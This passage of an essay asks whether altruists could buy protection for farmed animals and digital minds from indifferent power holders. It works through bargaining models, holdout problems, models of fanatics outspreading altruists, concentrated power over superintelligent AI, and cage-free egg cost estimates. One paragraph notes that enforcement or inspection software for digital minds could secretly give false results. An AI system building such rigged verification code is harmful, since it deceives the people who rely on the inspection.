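Easygoers sell distant space cheaply because they have no use for it, but they may find a use once they are rich. As people satisfy the wants that fade quickly, they spend more and more on whichever want fades most slowly. In the hopeful argument, this want is concern for others, but it could be a selfish one. The woman who gives away 99.9 percent of a $100 million income does so because her concern for strangers, though weak, stays constant as she spends more. If she instead had a weak, constant taste for shrines to herself, she would spend the same money on those.

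In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill list several self-centred desires that might never fade. Some people might collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. Others might want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has, and two such people could keep outbidding each other as long as there was space to buy. Advanced technology would also create new ways to spend money on oneself. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that within rich countries today, wealthier people may give away a smaller share of their income than others.

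A shrine builder's new desire for galaxies need not make him hostile. He can remain indifferent to how his workers feel, and an altruist could still pay him to treat them well. But she can no longer offer him her best deal, the homebody's swap, which worked only because the homebody had no use for distant galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the related point that a bargain struck today might satisfy people who only want an ordinary comfortable life, but the same people could be much harder to satisfy after they become very rich.

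They also guess that, when the bargaining takes place, altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences, who always want more resources, as in the population overall. If 1 person in 10,000 is an altruist, altruists would then make up about 1 in 1,000 of this group. Assuming that nearly all altruists belong to it, the group is about a tenth of the population. If everyone else in it were a rival, altruists could expect about 0.1 percent of distant space, compared with 50 percent in Forethought's other example. The gap comes entirely from different assumptions about how many people will compete.

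There are arguments for both assumptions. Today, very few people care what happens in distant galaxies, and those who do are unusually altruistic, which suggests that rivals will be about as rare as altruists. But many more people might develop linear preferences if they became wealthier or thought about their values with the help of superintelligent AI.

People with similar values can also be the worst trading partners. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods. No single act of worship can honour both gods, so Annie and Bob have little to offer each other. Either could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Similarly, an altruist who wants flourishing minds of every kind might compete fiercely with someone who wants only flourishing humans, but trade easily with someone who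 just wants a nice house.

### Fanatics who spread faster than altruists

Christiano was confident that altruists would gain influence over time because competition rewards patience. In *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2024), Crawford objects that religious extremists, Nazis, Maoists and ethnic supremacists have also had plans for the distant future. Some of these groups would compete with altruists for resources, and others would want their enemies to suffer.

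Crawford's model uses the replicator equation, which biologists and economists use to study how a population changes. Each group spreads at its own rate, through children or converts. A group's share of the population grows when its rate is above the population average and shrinks when it is below.

Altruists start with 1 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. A group of fanatics starts with 0.2 percent and spreads at 1.8. Everyone else spreads at 1. The average rate starts only slightly above 1, so both small groups grow quickly at the expense of the majority. As they grow, the average rises, and once it passes 1.5, the altruists' share begins to shrink, although they still win converts at the same rate. Their share peaks at just over 20 percent after about 8.4 units of time, when the fanatics have about half the population. A unit could be years or decades, depending on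 how fast the groups spread. After 15 units, the altruists are down to about 5 percent and the fanatics have almost all the rest.

If the model had no fanatics, the altruists would eventually take over completely. Their advantage over the indifferent majority therefore does not protect them from a group that spreads slightly faster, even if that group starts out a fifth their size.

Crawford thinks it implausible that any fanatical group would spread faster than altruists forever, but equally implausible that altruists would always spread faster than every fanatical group. In a second version of the model, altruists start with 5 percent and spread steadily at 1.5, while ten fanatical groups start with 9.5 percent each and take turns spreading fastest. At any moment one of these groups spreads at 2 and the other nine at 0.8, so each averages 0.92 over a full cycle. Altruists can end up outnumbering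 the fanatics, even though some fanatical group is always growing faster than they are.

Fanatics have historically had some advantages that the model doesn't explain. Fanatical movements have often spread fastest in times of fear and upheaval, when people want a simple creed and a group to belong to. Fanatics are also more willing to seize power and silence critics, so they can be dangerous even with few followers. Altruists may be better at working out what is true and at cooperating with others, which could give each of them more influence. But they tend to worry about unforeseen consequences and whether their values are right, so they may hesitate to do anything drastic. Selfish politicians don't have these doubts, and they can change the distant future even if they have no interest in it. Crawford concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign probabilities to any of this.

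The model's results are discouraging about who will inherit the future, but less so about whether altruists can buy protection. At their peak, the altruists hold a fifth of all influence, far more than the hopeful argument requires. They could use it to buy protection under contracts that outlast their decline. This would work only if the contracts also bound the fanatics, who would by then be strong enough to break any promise that depended on their goodwill.

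### One ruler or many

A single ruler would remove the problem of rivals and fanatics, unless that ruler was a fanatic. In Forethought's example, a randomly chosen ruler has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an altruist. If he isn't, any altruists among his subjects have nothing to trade with. Moorhouse and MacAskill count concentrated power among the main obstacles to moral trade because the fewer people who hold power, the more likely it is that none of them has the right values.

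*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* disputes this pessimism. It argues that a ruler's values on his first day matter less than what he becomes over centuries, and that secure power "probably purifies" the person who holds it. The argument has three steps:

1. People's circumstances shape how they behave, and over time their characters too.
2. Past rulers behaved badly largely because they were afraid of losing power, short of resources or surrounded by flatterers.
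3. Someone with a loyal superintelligent AI and no rivals would be completely safe, could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself, and could get an honest answer to any question.

The essay puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent. It predicts that most people who reflected in such conditions would come to care about a wide range of other sentient beings, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. It also argues that many independent owners of powerful AI would be more dangerous than one. Any of them might invent a decisive weapon, so each would have reason to strike first, and the most vicious might win. If that is right, fear alone could make indifferent power holders hostile in a multipolar world.

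The historical evidence in the essay is thin. Its main example is serfdom in imperial Russia, where the author says nobles mistreated their serfs mostly for money and rarely out of sadism. The author admits that all the information about the period came from two AI models. Other examples are better known, such as Leopold II's brutality in the Congo for rubber, and famines under dictators, in which bad management killed far more people than malice did.

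A commenter on the essay replied that people who torture others for a small profit are already evil, even if they wouldn't do it at a loss. The author answered that profit would no longer matter to a ruler whose AI could produce anything. This answer works better for human subjects than for digital minds. A ruler would not need human labour, but his AI might use vast numbers of digital workers to produce his wealth, and treating them well could slow the work slightly. People's kindness to pets isn't very reassuring either, since millions of people who love their dogs buy meat from factory farms.

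The essay lists the risk that a basically good ruler might never recognise sentient AI as deserving moral concern. In a multipolar world, other power holders might correct his mistake. Forethought suggests that someone with rare values could use AI to develop the best case for those values and then try to persuade the other power holders. People without power could make the same case, but they might lack access to the best AI, and a ruler could ignore them.

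Much therefore depends on whether a secure ruler would ask hard questions and act on the answers. According to the essay, he would, because an honest AI would flatter him only if he told it to, and he would remember giving the order. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more doubtful. They observe that politicians today pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their goals, not whether the goals are wrong. They also think most people would reject advice from a wiser version of themselves if it seemed too strange.

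Both sides see advantages in a small group over a single ruler. The essay argues that a cooperative group controlling one AI would be less likely to put a horrible person in charge. Forethought thinks that most of the benefit of having equals who argue back comes from increasing the number of power holders from one to between 10 and 100. In its example, though, a group of 100 still has a 99 percent chance of including no altruist.

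## What sellers of protection can charge

A power holder who doesn't care how his digital workers feel may still care a great deal about money. If he learns that someone would pay far more for their good treatment than it costs him, he has a strong reason to charge that much. The argument that a caring minority can buy protection assumes that good treatment costs little to provide, but altruists have to pay the seller's price, which may be much higher than his cost.

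### One buyer and one seller

Suppose decent treatment costs a holder 1 a year and is worth 100 a year to the only altruist who wants it. Any price between 1 and 100 leaves both better off. In John Nash's standard bargaining model, two equally strong bargainers settle on the price that maximizes the product of their gains compared with having no deal. At a price of *p*, the holder gains *p* − 1 and the altruist gains 100 − *p*. The product is largest at 50.5, so the altruist pays about fifty times what the protection costs the holder.

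How much she values protection affects this price far more than the holder's costs do. If protection were worth 1,000 to her, the price would rise from 50.5 to 500.5. If a better design halved his costs, the price would fall only from 50.5 to 50.25.

The altruist and the holder may not have equal bargaining power. An altruist who thinks that every week of delay means another week of suffering will find it hard to wait, while for the holder delay only means being paid later. If this lets him take 80 percent of the total gain, the price is 80.2. But if she can make a single final offer and he believes it is final, she pays barely more than 1.

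The price also depends on what would happen without a deal, a point Forethought makes about bargaining in general. Suppose there is an even chance that a new law will soon force the holder to treat his workers decently at his own expense. Without a deal, he expects to lose 0.5 and the altruist expects to get something worth 50. He will accept anything above 0.5, she will pay at most 50, and splitting the gains equally gives a price of 25.25. A campaign for such a law could halve the price of protection even if the law never passed.

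*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase 1960) describes a similar case in which a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat his crops. If the law allows this, the farmer will pay the rancher to keep fewer cattle, but never more than $9 a year, because he could put up a fence for that amount. An altruist who has another way to get what she wants can limit the price in the same way. Coase also considered a rancher who has to pay for the damage and wants the farmer to leave a strip of land unplanted. He thought the payment would depend on the two men's "shrewdness" as bargainers, and would affect how much money each had but not how they used the land.

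The price affects how much an altruist with a limited budget can protect. With 101 to spend, she could protect 101 groups of workers if sellers charged only their cost of 1 each, but only two groups if they charged 50.5 each.

Coase's argument became the basis of the Coase theorem, which Dixit and Olson challenged. Medema (2020) notes in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that costless bargaining leads to an efficient use of resources whoever holds the rights at the start, but leads to the *same* use only under further conditions. One condition is that lack of wealth doesn't stop anyone from acting on what they value, which may well not hold for altruists. Suppose better housing for some hens would cost a farmer $1,000. An altruist has only $500, but if she had the right to insist on the housing, she wouldn't give it up for less than $1,500. If the farmer has the right to use cages, the hens stay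 in them because she can't pay him enough to switch. If she has the right to forbid cages, the hens get better housing because he won't pay $1,500 to avoid a $1,000 expense. Both outcomes are efficient in the economist's sense.

According to Medema, Coase used costless bargaining as a useful fiction and didn't set out to propose a theorem. He spent about two thirds of the article on a world where bargaining is costly.

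### Hiding how much one cares

If visible concern raises the price, an altruist might try to look less concerned than she is. The holder can likewise exaggerate his costs. Each may get a better price this way, but some deals that would have helped both will fail.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of bargaining rules can fully solve this problem. In their model, one seller owns something that one buyer wants. Each knows what it is worth to him, but only the range of what it might be worth to the other. Either can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. If the two ranges overlap, no rules can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

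Suppose a farmer's cost of better housing could be anything from $0 to $1,000, and so could its value to an altruist, with every amount equally likely. They agree to each write down a price and to trade at the average of the two if the altruist's price is at least as high as the farmer's. In equilibrium, the farmer writes down two thirds of his true cost plus $250, and the altruist two thirds of her true value plus about $83. If his cost is $400 and her value is $600, he asks for $517 and she offers $483. The hens stay in their cages, although any price between $400 and $600 would have suited both.

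Under these rules they trade only when her value exceeds his cost by at least $250, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules would produce a larger total gain on average. About 44 percent of the worthwhile deals fail, but these are the deals with the smallest gains, so the two lose only about 16 percent of the possible gain. That loss is modest by the altruist's own measure, but hens on the farms where deals fail get no protection.

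The theorem doesn't apply when the ranges of possible costs and values don't overlap, and supporters of the hopeful argument expect them not to. If everyone knows that decent treatment costs the seller at most 5 and is worth at least 20 to the altruist, a fixed price of 10 always produces a deal. But the seller may not accept a fixed price. Suppose his cost is 1 and he thinks the altruist values protection at either 20 or 100, with equal probability. If he can name a final price, asking just under 20 earns him about 19 for certain, while asking just under 100 earns him about 99 half the time, an average of 49.5. He asks for the higher price, and half the time his workers go unprotected, even though everyone knew a deal was worthwhile.

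### Many sellers and a fixed budget

An altruist with many possible sellers can turn down one who asks too much. Competition among sellers should push the price down towards their costs, unless altruists have so much money that they start competing with one another.

Suppose *n* identical sellers each hold one group of beings, and decent treatment costs each of them *c*. Altruists have a total budget of *B* for protection and will spend it on nothing else. The price at which the amount they want to buy equals the amount on sale is *c* or *B*/*n*, whichever is larger. With 100 sellers and a cost of 1, the results are:

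| Altruists' budget | Price | Groups protected | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 4 | 100 | 300 |

With a budget of 50, half the sellers have no buyer, so any seller who asks for more than 1 loses the sale to one of them. With a budget of 400, altruists would want to protect 400 groups at a price of 1, but only 100 exist. Altruists who miss out offer more, until the price reaches 4. Once the budget covers every seller's costs, any extra money goes to the sellers and protects no additional groups.

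These figures depend on several assumptions. All the sellers have the same costs and hold the same number of beings, and a rising price doesn't attract new sellers, although it did attract new bird trappers. Each altruist buys separately, takes the market price as given, and thinks protection is worth at least that much. The budget also has no other use. If altruists could protect equally needy beings elsewhere for 2 each, they would stop bidding here at 2.

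Altruists could do much better by putting their 400 into one fund that offers every seller 1.10 and refuses to pay more. A seller who accepts gains 0.10 and one who refuses gains nothing, so all 100 groups get protection for 110, and the fund keeps 290. But this would work only if altruists resisted the temptation to let others pay into the fund and sellers believed the offer was final. Sellers might also unite. A cartel of all 100 would have total costs of 100 and face a buyer willing to pay up to 400. Splitting the difference of 300 equally would give a total price of 250, or 2.50 for each group.

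A fund can weaken a cartel by announcing that it will buy from only 95 of the 100 sellers. No seller wants to be left out, so each has a reason to undercut the rest. But five groups stay unprotected, and if the sellers expect the fund to come back later and offer the last five a higher price, each will try to sell last.

A uniform price costs the fund more when sellers' costs differ. Suppose 50 sellers have costs of 1 and another 50 have costs of 3. The lowest price that all of them will accept is 3, so the fund pays 300 to cover costs of 200. It could save 100 by paying each seller only their own cost, but then the sellers with costs of 1 would claim costs of 3.

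When buyers can't see sellers' costs, trade usually suffers less in a large market than between two people, because a seller who exaggerates his costs in a large market mostly loses customers. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, which builds on Myerson and Satterthwaite's work, cites a long line of research that found markets come close to full efficiency as buyers and sellers become numerous.

### When a single refusal spoils the deal

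Competition between sellers helps the altruist because protection from one seller is often worth buying even if others refuse. If 99 farmers remove their cages and one refuses, the hens on 99 farms are still better off. So the last farmer can't turn down a price that covers his costs and hold out for a higher one, unless the altruist is determined to have every farm.

Some protection is worth little unless everybody joins. Suppose ten companies each have a copy of a program that runs a mind in constant agony. If nine delete their copies, the tenth can still make a million more. Or suppose migrating animals need an unfenced route across ten properties. They gain nothing from nine open properties if the tenth is fenced. In both cases, each owner can block the protection by refusing to join, so each can charge for agreeing.

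Property developers know the problem well, because a railway or housing estate may need land from every owner along its route or on its site. *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements* (Kominers and Weyl, 2012) describes the Colombian government's attempts to assemble land for housing and infrastructure. Hundreds of owners had to agree, and many demanded a disproportionate share of the total gain. American regulators faced a similar difficulty when they wanted to combine scattered radio frequencies into large continuous blocks.

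Holding out can prevent a deal altogether. Suppose deleting the program costs each of ten companies 1, and having every copy gone is worth 20 to an altruist. She negotiates with one company at a time, pays each one before approaching the next, and splits the remaining gain equally with it. When only the tenth company is left, its consent is worth the full 20 to her, so she would pay it 10.5. Reaching that point is therefore worth only 9.5 to her, so she would pay the ninth company 5.25. By the same reasoning, the eighth would get about 2.63 and the seventh about 1.31. That makes reaching the seventh company worth only about 0.31 to her, which is less than the sixth company's cost of 1. She never starts, even though success is worth 20 to her and would cost the companies only 10 in total.

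She could instead offer each company 1.50 on condition that all ten sign. She would then pay nothing if the deal failed, and any company that refused would lose its own gain of 0.50. But each company might still refuse, hoping for a better offer.

Hidden losses make unanimous deals even harder to reach. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a group that can accept a proposal only if every member agrees, and in which only the individual member knows how much he would gain or lose. They proved that, under very mild conditions, the chance that the group accepts an efficient proposal falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that accepting would be efficient.

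Suppose 1,000 sellers each have a cost of either 0 or 3, with equal probability. Altruists will pay up to 2,000 in total if every seller agrees. The sellers' total cost will be about 1,500, so the deal is almost certainly worthwhile. An organiser asks each seller for his cost and promises to cover it. A seller with no costs can claim 3, because one false claim among 1,000 hardly changes the chance that the deal goes ahead, and he collects 3 if it does. When everyone reasons this way, the claims total 3,000, which is more than the altruists will pay, and there is no deal.

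If each sale added some protection on its own, the same hidden costs would do much less harm. About half the sellers would have no costs and would accept an offer just above 0. Even at a price of 3 per group, the altruists could protect 666 groups with their 2,000.

Kominers and Weyl (2011), in *Concordance among holdouts*, make the same contrast with ordinary auctions, where extra competition can reduce the problems. In their 2010 paper of the same title, they propose a partial remedy. The sellers divide the proceeds by shares that someone else fixed in advance, so nobody gains a larger share by holding out, and a tax charges each seller for the effect of their demands on the others. The outcome approaches full efficiency as the number of sellers grows. But the remedy respects each owner's rights only approximately, so some owners may have to sell for less than they would have accepted.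 Governments already go further when they use eminent domain, the power to take private land for a price. Kominers and Weyl conclude that rules which fully respect sellers' rights can't solve the problem, while compulsion can lead to wasteful and unfair projects. Independent power holders have no authority above them that could compel a sale.

Laboratory experiments suggest that holding out may be less destructive than the theory implies, at least on a small scale. In Winn and McCarter's experiments on land assembly, participants lost 18.1 percent of the possible gain to delays and failed deals. Much of the delay came from buyers who offered too little rather than sellers who held out. When buyers could turn to a less valuable piece of land, deals almost never failed and the loss fell to 11.5 percent. Giving buyers the power of eminent domain didn't reduce the loss, which was 18.6 percent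 because participants spent money trying to influence the official price.

An altruist who needs unanimous agreement should therefore look for a fallback, such as another route for the animals, before she starts to negotiate. If she needs every copy of a program deleted, she may have no fallback.

For most of the protection in the hopeful argument, each purchase adds to the total whether or not other holders sell. One holder's digital workers can have decent conditions whatever happens to another's, so a stubborn seller endangers only the beings he holds. The exception is when customers or work can move to the holders who refuse. If 90 of 100 farms remove their cages and egg buyers switch to the other ten, those ten may expand, and the altruist will have bought much less protection than she thought.

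### What advanced AI could change

Coase noted that making a deal involves finding the other party, telling them what is on offer, negotiating, writing a contract, and checking that they keep to it. Forethought expects AI delegates to make the costs of this work tiny.

Hidden information is a harder obstacle. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi's paper on whether competition or deliberate choice will shape the long run, describes several technologies that might reduce it. Reliable lie detectors could show how determined someone is. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, let a person prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a company might prove that its costs exceed 3 without opening its accounts. If such proofs were cheap, sellers with high costs would use them to justify a high price. Buyers could then assume that a seller who offered no proof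 had low costs, so sellers could no longer benefit from exaggerating their costs.

Assadi also considers ways to make promises believable. The parties could put large sums in escrow and lose them if they broke the agreement, or jointly build a "treaty bot", a robot that would enforce it. But they would have to trust each other's engineering. In 2015, a programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear inspection software that looked correct but secretly gave false results. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead. An inspection program for digital minds could have similar flaws, and a holder who wanted to cheat would have good reason to add them. Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that future technology will favour openness over deception.

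Even with perfect honesty and perfect contracts, the parties would have to bargain over the price. The altruist in the first example paid 50.5 when both sides knew everything. Openness could cost her money, because she could no longer pretend to care less than she does. Better contracts would help whoever committed first. But a holder could bind himself never to accept less than 90, while the altruist bound herself never to pay more than 10. If both did so before learning of the other's commitment, they would lose a deal worth 99 to them together, because neither could undo the commitment.

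AI is therefore most likely to help where each seller's protection adds to the total and many sellers compete. It could find the cheapest sellers, verify their costs, and manage thousands of contracts for a united fund, but it might be just as useful to a cartel of sellers. Where every seller has to agree, proof of costs would deal with the problem that Mailath and Postlewaite identified, but each seller would still have a veto and a reason to charge for not using it.

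### Sellers whom the offer offends

A farmer may refuse money to change how he keeps his hens because he takes the offer as an accusation of cruelty. Other people dislike any deal that puts a price on a moral belief. If such refusals are common, an altruist can't buy much protection even where providing it costs almost nothing.

Some evidence comes from *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft of a study by the Oxford political scientist Krzysztof Pelc. In the first of two experiments, 2,244 Americans imagined that they were about to give $100 to a political cause, that someone else was about to give $100 to the opposing cause, and that a friend suggested both give the money to a charity they like instead, such as a children's hospital. Of the half who considered a deal between a Democrat and a Republican, 86 percent said they would accept it, compared with 73 percent of the half who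 considered a deal between supporters and opponents of abortion rights.

The second experiment made the deal less attractive. Pelc ran it in the last days before the 2024 presidential election, recruited only Democrats and Republicans, and replaced the charity with a programme to conserve public parks. Of the 2,139 participants, 83 percent still accepted. Among strong partisans, 78 percent accepted, compared with 88 percent of moderates. The other person's strength of partisanship made almost no difference.

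Participants in the first experiment also chose their main reason for hesitating:

| Main concern | Party deal | Abortion deal |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People shouldn't make deals based on political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| Accepting would betray my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| My side uses donations more effectively | 12% | 14% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

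Distrust was the most common specific concern, and reliable contracts might remove it. But they would not address the concerns of the 18 percent in the party deal and 29 percent in the abortion deal who chose one of the two principled objections. Many of these people may still have accepted the deal, since everyone had to answer the question about objections.

How people think about a deal also affects whether they accept it. Some participants first read a short explanation of how members of Congress trade votes. This made them less willing to accept, though Pelc had expected it to make moral trade seem normal. The effect was stronger among people who judge actions by duties and disappeared among those who judge them by results. An altruist might therefore do better to offer a farmer a premium for cage-free eggs than to propose a moral trade.

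The study is only indirect evidence about buying protection. No real money changed hands, and each side gave up the same thing for a cause that both liked. An altruist who offers a farmer cash is asking him to change how he works, which he may find more insulting than a matched sacrifice. But a farmer who is indifferent to his hens' welfare has no moral belief about them to violate, so he may have less reason to object than a committed Democrat or Republican.

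Refusals on principle do limited damage when each holder who sells protects some beings, whatever the other holders do. If 83 percent of holders were willing to sell, altruists with enough money could protect the beings held by those 83 percent. But if protection required ten holders to agree, and each independently had an 83 percent chance of being willing, all ten would agree only about 16 percent of the time.

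An altruist could also buy out a holder who refuses. Coase pointed out that a firm can replace bargaining between several owners by acquiring all their rights and deciding how to use them. A farmer who would never take money to remove his cages might still sell the farm when he retires, and the new owner could then remove them. The altruist would have to pay for the whole farm to change the housing, but she would own the farm afterward. The plan could fail if the farmer guessed why she wanted it.

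## How much protection would have to be bought

Even if an altruist finds willing sellers and agrees on a fair price per being, the total cost depends on how many beings need protection. A minority that could easily pay for better conditions for a thousand hens may be far too poor to do the same for seven billion.

### The affordability condition

Suppose altruists hold a share *a* of all resources and everyone else holds the remaining 1 − *a*. Treating unrepresented beings well would cost a fraction *c* of what everyone else holds, and sellers charge *m* times their costs. The bill is *c* × *m* × (1 − *a*), so altruists can afford it only if

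*a* ≥ *c* × *m* × (1 − *a*)

Altruists might hold 1 percent of all resources and face sellers who charge only their costs, so *m* is 1. If good treatment costs 2 percent of what everyone else holds, the altruists would need 1.98 percent of all resources to buy it, nearly twice what they own. If it costs 0.5 percent, they would need 0.495 percent, about half their wealth.

The smallest share that would be enough is *cm*/(1 + *cm*):

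| Cost of good treatment (*c*) | Sellers charge their costs | Sellers charge 5 times their costs | Sellers charge 20 times their costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 10% | 9% | 33% | 67% |

A high seller's margin hurts altruists as much as an equally high cost. If sellers know how much the altruists care, or if any one seller can block the deal, the sellers' margins could easily matter more than their costs.

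The cost *c* is an average over all the other power holders, including those who hold no unrepresented beings. If digital workers use a tenth of everyone else's resources, and humane treatment makes them 5 percent more expensive to run, *c* is 0.5 percent. The share *a* should include only what altruists are willing to spend on protection, so people who own 1 percent of the world's resources but would spend a tenth of their share count for 0.1 percent. A minority of one person in a million, with average wealth, could pay only if good treatment cost the others no more than a millionth of what they have.

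The condition also assumes that everyone values resources equally, which was not true in the homebody's swap. If sellers value what an altruist gives up ten times as highly as she does, she can compensate them for losses ten times as large with the same sacrifice.

### How many animals there are

People killed about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. That was 1.85 percent more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87 percent. Most were chickens, followed by 4.2 billion ducks, which outnumbered pigs, sheep and cows combined.

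Far more farmed animals live in water than on land. Official statistics give fish by weight, so researchers estimate their number from typical weights at slaughter. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* puts the number slaughtered in 2022 at 130 billion, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. Farms also kill about 440 billion shrimp a year, according to *Beneath the Surface* by the donor network Farmed Animal Funders. The total weight of farmed aquatic animals recently passed 100 million tonnes a year for the first time, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026).

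The numbers are far larger for wild animals. Anthis and Paez (2021) suggest in *Moral circle expansion* that there may be trillions of wild birds and mammals and more than a quintillion insects and other tiny animals. At one cent each, helping a quintillion insects would cost $10,000 trillion, or about 90 times the world's annual output. There is also usually no seller who could be paid just the extra cost of decent treatment, so whoever wants to help wild animals has to pay for the whole intervention.

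### The bill for one reform

Moving hens out of cages is a good test because it is among the best-studied welfare reforms. In 2020, 7.9 billion hens laid 1.6 trillion eggs, according to Compassion in Food Business' *Review of Global Egg Production 2023* (2023). About 84 percent of commercial hens lived in cages, mostly bare ones.

Estimates of the extra cost vary with the country and with who makes them:

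- The Humane League, a group that campaigns against cages, says cage-free eggs cost 19 cents a dozen more to produce.
- American egg producers put the increase at 8 to 19 percent or more in an industry-backed study, reported in Informa Markets' *Study from academia, egg producers and FMI examines lack of consumer demand*. They said cage-free houses need two to three times as much labour.
- For the European Union, Godfroy, Muro and colleagues, in *Financing the transition to cage‑free farming in the EU*, give increases in running costs of 22 percent for barns and 34 percent for free range.

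At 19 cents a dozen, taking every caged hen in the world out of her cage would cost about $21 billion a year, or a little over $3 a hen. Compassion in Food Business values the world's egg production at $113 billion, and a 22 percent increase on the caged part also comes to about $21 billion. An 8 percent increase would come to under $8 billion, and a 34 percent increase to about $32 billion. These figures are rough because they apply American or European costs to farms that are mostly elsewhere.

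Animal advocates have far less money than this. *State of the Movement 2024* (Driscoll 2025) surveyed 211 organisations that work for animals farmed or caught for food and found that they spent $259.6 million in a year. The survey missed some groups, but not enough to make up the difference.

Buying protection in a single rich region would be less hopeless. The United States produced 7.86 billion table eggs in December 2025, and about 48 percent of its hens were cage-free by May 2026, according to the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*. PoultryMed's *EU egg market report* (2025) puts EU production in 2024 at 6.66 million tonnes, or roughly 120 billion eggs. About a third of the EU's hens are still in cages. The table uses 19 cents a dozen throughout.

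| Area | Eggs from caged hens each year | Extra cost each year | Compared with the advocacy budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1.35 trillion | $21 billion | 82 times |
| United States | 49 billion | $0.8 billion | 3 times |
| European Union | 42 billion | $0.7 billion | 2.6 times |

The European figure may be too high. The European Commission is due to propose a ban on cages on 9 December 2026. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) describes a leaked draft that puts the extra cost at 0.3 euro cents per egg, including 0.1 cents for ending the killing of male chicks. If the other 0.2 cents is an average over all the EU's eggs, ending cages there would cost about €250 million a year, close to the 211 organisations' total spending.

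For the hopeful argument, though, it is better to compare the cost with the whole world's output, which is roughly $110 trillion a year. The $21 billion is about 0.02 percent of that. A small minority could pay it, but too few people are willing to, so the hens stay in their cages. Altruists with 1 percent of the world's income could cover the full cost with a fiftieth of what they earn. So could 2 percent of the world's people, if they had average incomes and each gave 1 percent.

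Cages are only one problem. World Animal Protection's *Higher welfare chicken farming is not as expensive as you thought* estimates that better indoor conditions for meat chickens would raise production costs by 6.4 to 13.4 percent. If all animal farming made up 2 percent of world output, and decent treatment raised its costs by a quarter, *c* would be 0.5 percent. Altruists with 1 percent of world income would then have to spend half their income.

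Helping farmed fish could cost little per fish but a lot in total. Most suffocate in air or icy water without being stunned first. Stunning them at one cent each would cost $1.3 billion a year, five times the advocacy budget. Yet Driscoll found that land animals received more than six times as much of that budget as aquatic animals.

Advocates may get more money. *The $120 Million Question*, an appeal aimed partly at newly wealthy donors from Anthropic, says the four largest funds for effective animal advocacy could use about $120 million more in the coming year. Even if advocates spent that sum and their entire current budget on hens, they could cover less than 2 percent of the cost of making the world's egg farms cage-free.

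### Why advocates campaign instead of buying

Advocates rarely pay farmers. They spend most of their money trying to change what companies, governments and the public do, and for hens this has been much cheaper. The Humane League's *2026 room for funding* (2025) estimates that the group's corporate campaigns cost about 50 cents for each hen spared a cage. Paying the farmer instead would cost over $3 per hen every year.

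Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* covers campaigns between 2005 and 2018. Paying farmers $3.20 per hen per year buys about a third of a year of cage-free life per dollar, so on these figures campaigns affected roughly 30 to 400 times as many chicken-years per dollar. The comparison somewhat favors campaigns because it leaves out volunteers' time and does not measure how much better each year became.

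Most of the difference arises because someone other than the altruists pays for the housing. When a supermarket gives in to a campaign, the extra 19 cents per dozen eggs falls on the supermarket, its suppliers or its customers. Campaigns like this work on companies that need a good reputation. A power holder who didn't depend on customers or voters would have no reason to give in, so altruists would have to pay him the full price.

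### Paying people to eat less meat

Altruists could also pay consumers, as Victoria does in the mixed version of Ord's moral trade. People kill about eleven land animals per person each year. If the average person would give up meat for $500 a year, altruists would pay about $45 per animal spared. Paying everyone would cost $4 trillion a year, or 3.6 percent of world output, nearly 200 times the bill for cage-free eggs.

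Altruists could lower the price by asking people to give up less. Since most of the eleven animals are chickens, someone who gave up only chicken would spare nearly as many as a vegetarian, and would probably want much less money. But if he ate farmed fish instead, he might cause more deaths than before.

The $500 figure is invented, and a real one would be hard to find by asking. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* describes a survey in California, Massachusetts and Nevada, which ban eggs from caged hens. Researchers asked people how much they would need to save before they accepted such eggs again. An altruist could similarly ask meat eaters how much they would need to be paid to give up meat, but people who expected a real offer would have a reason to name a high figure.

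Some of the money would also go to people who would have eaten less meat anyway. If one in five of those who took the payment were already about to give up meat, each person who gave it up because of the payment would cost 25 percent more.

### How fast the number of digital minds could grow

Owners can copy digital minds onto spare hardware, so the number of these minds could grow as fast as the hardware does. Shulman and Bostrom write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that people can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for more. They think the population could then grow exponentially or faster, and that in a fraction of a human lifetime it could go through changes that would take humans centuries.

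The early growth in digital minds might not need new hardware. *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, by Caviola's co-author on the survey of experts, notes that vast amounts of computing power will already exist when the first AI system that matters morally appears. The experts' forecasts suggest that such systems' collective capacity for welfare would overtake that of humanity five to ten years after the first one appeared.

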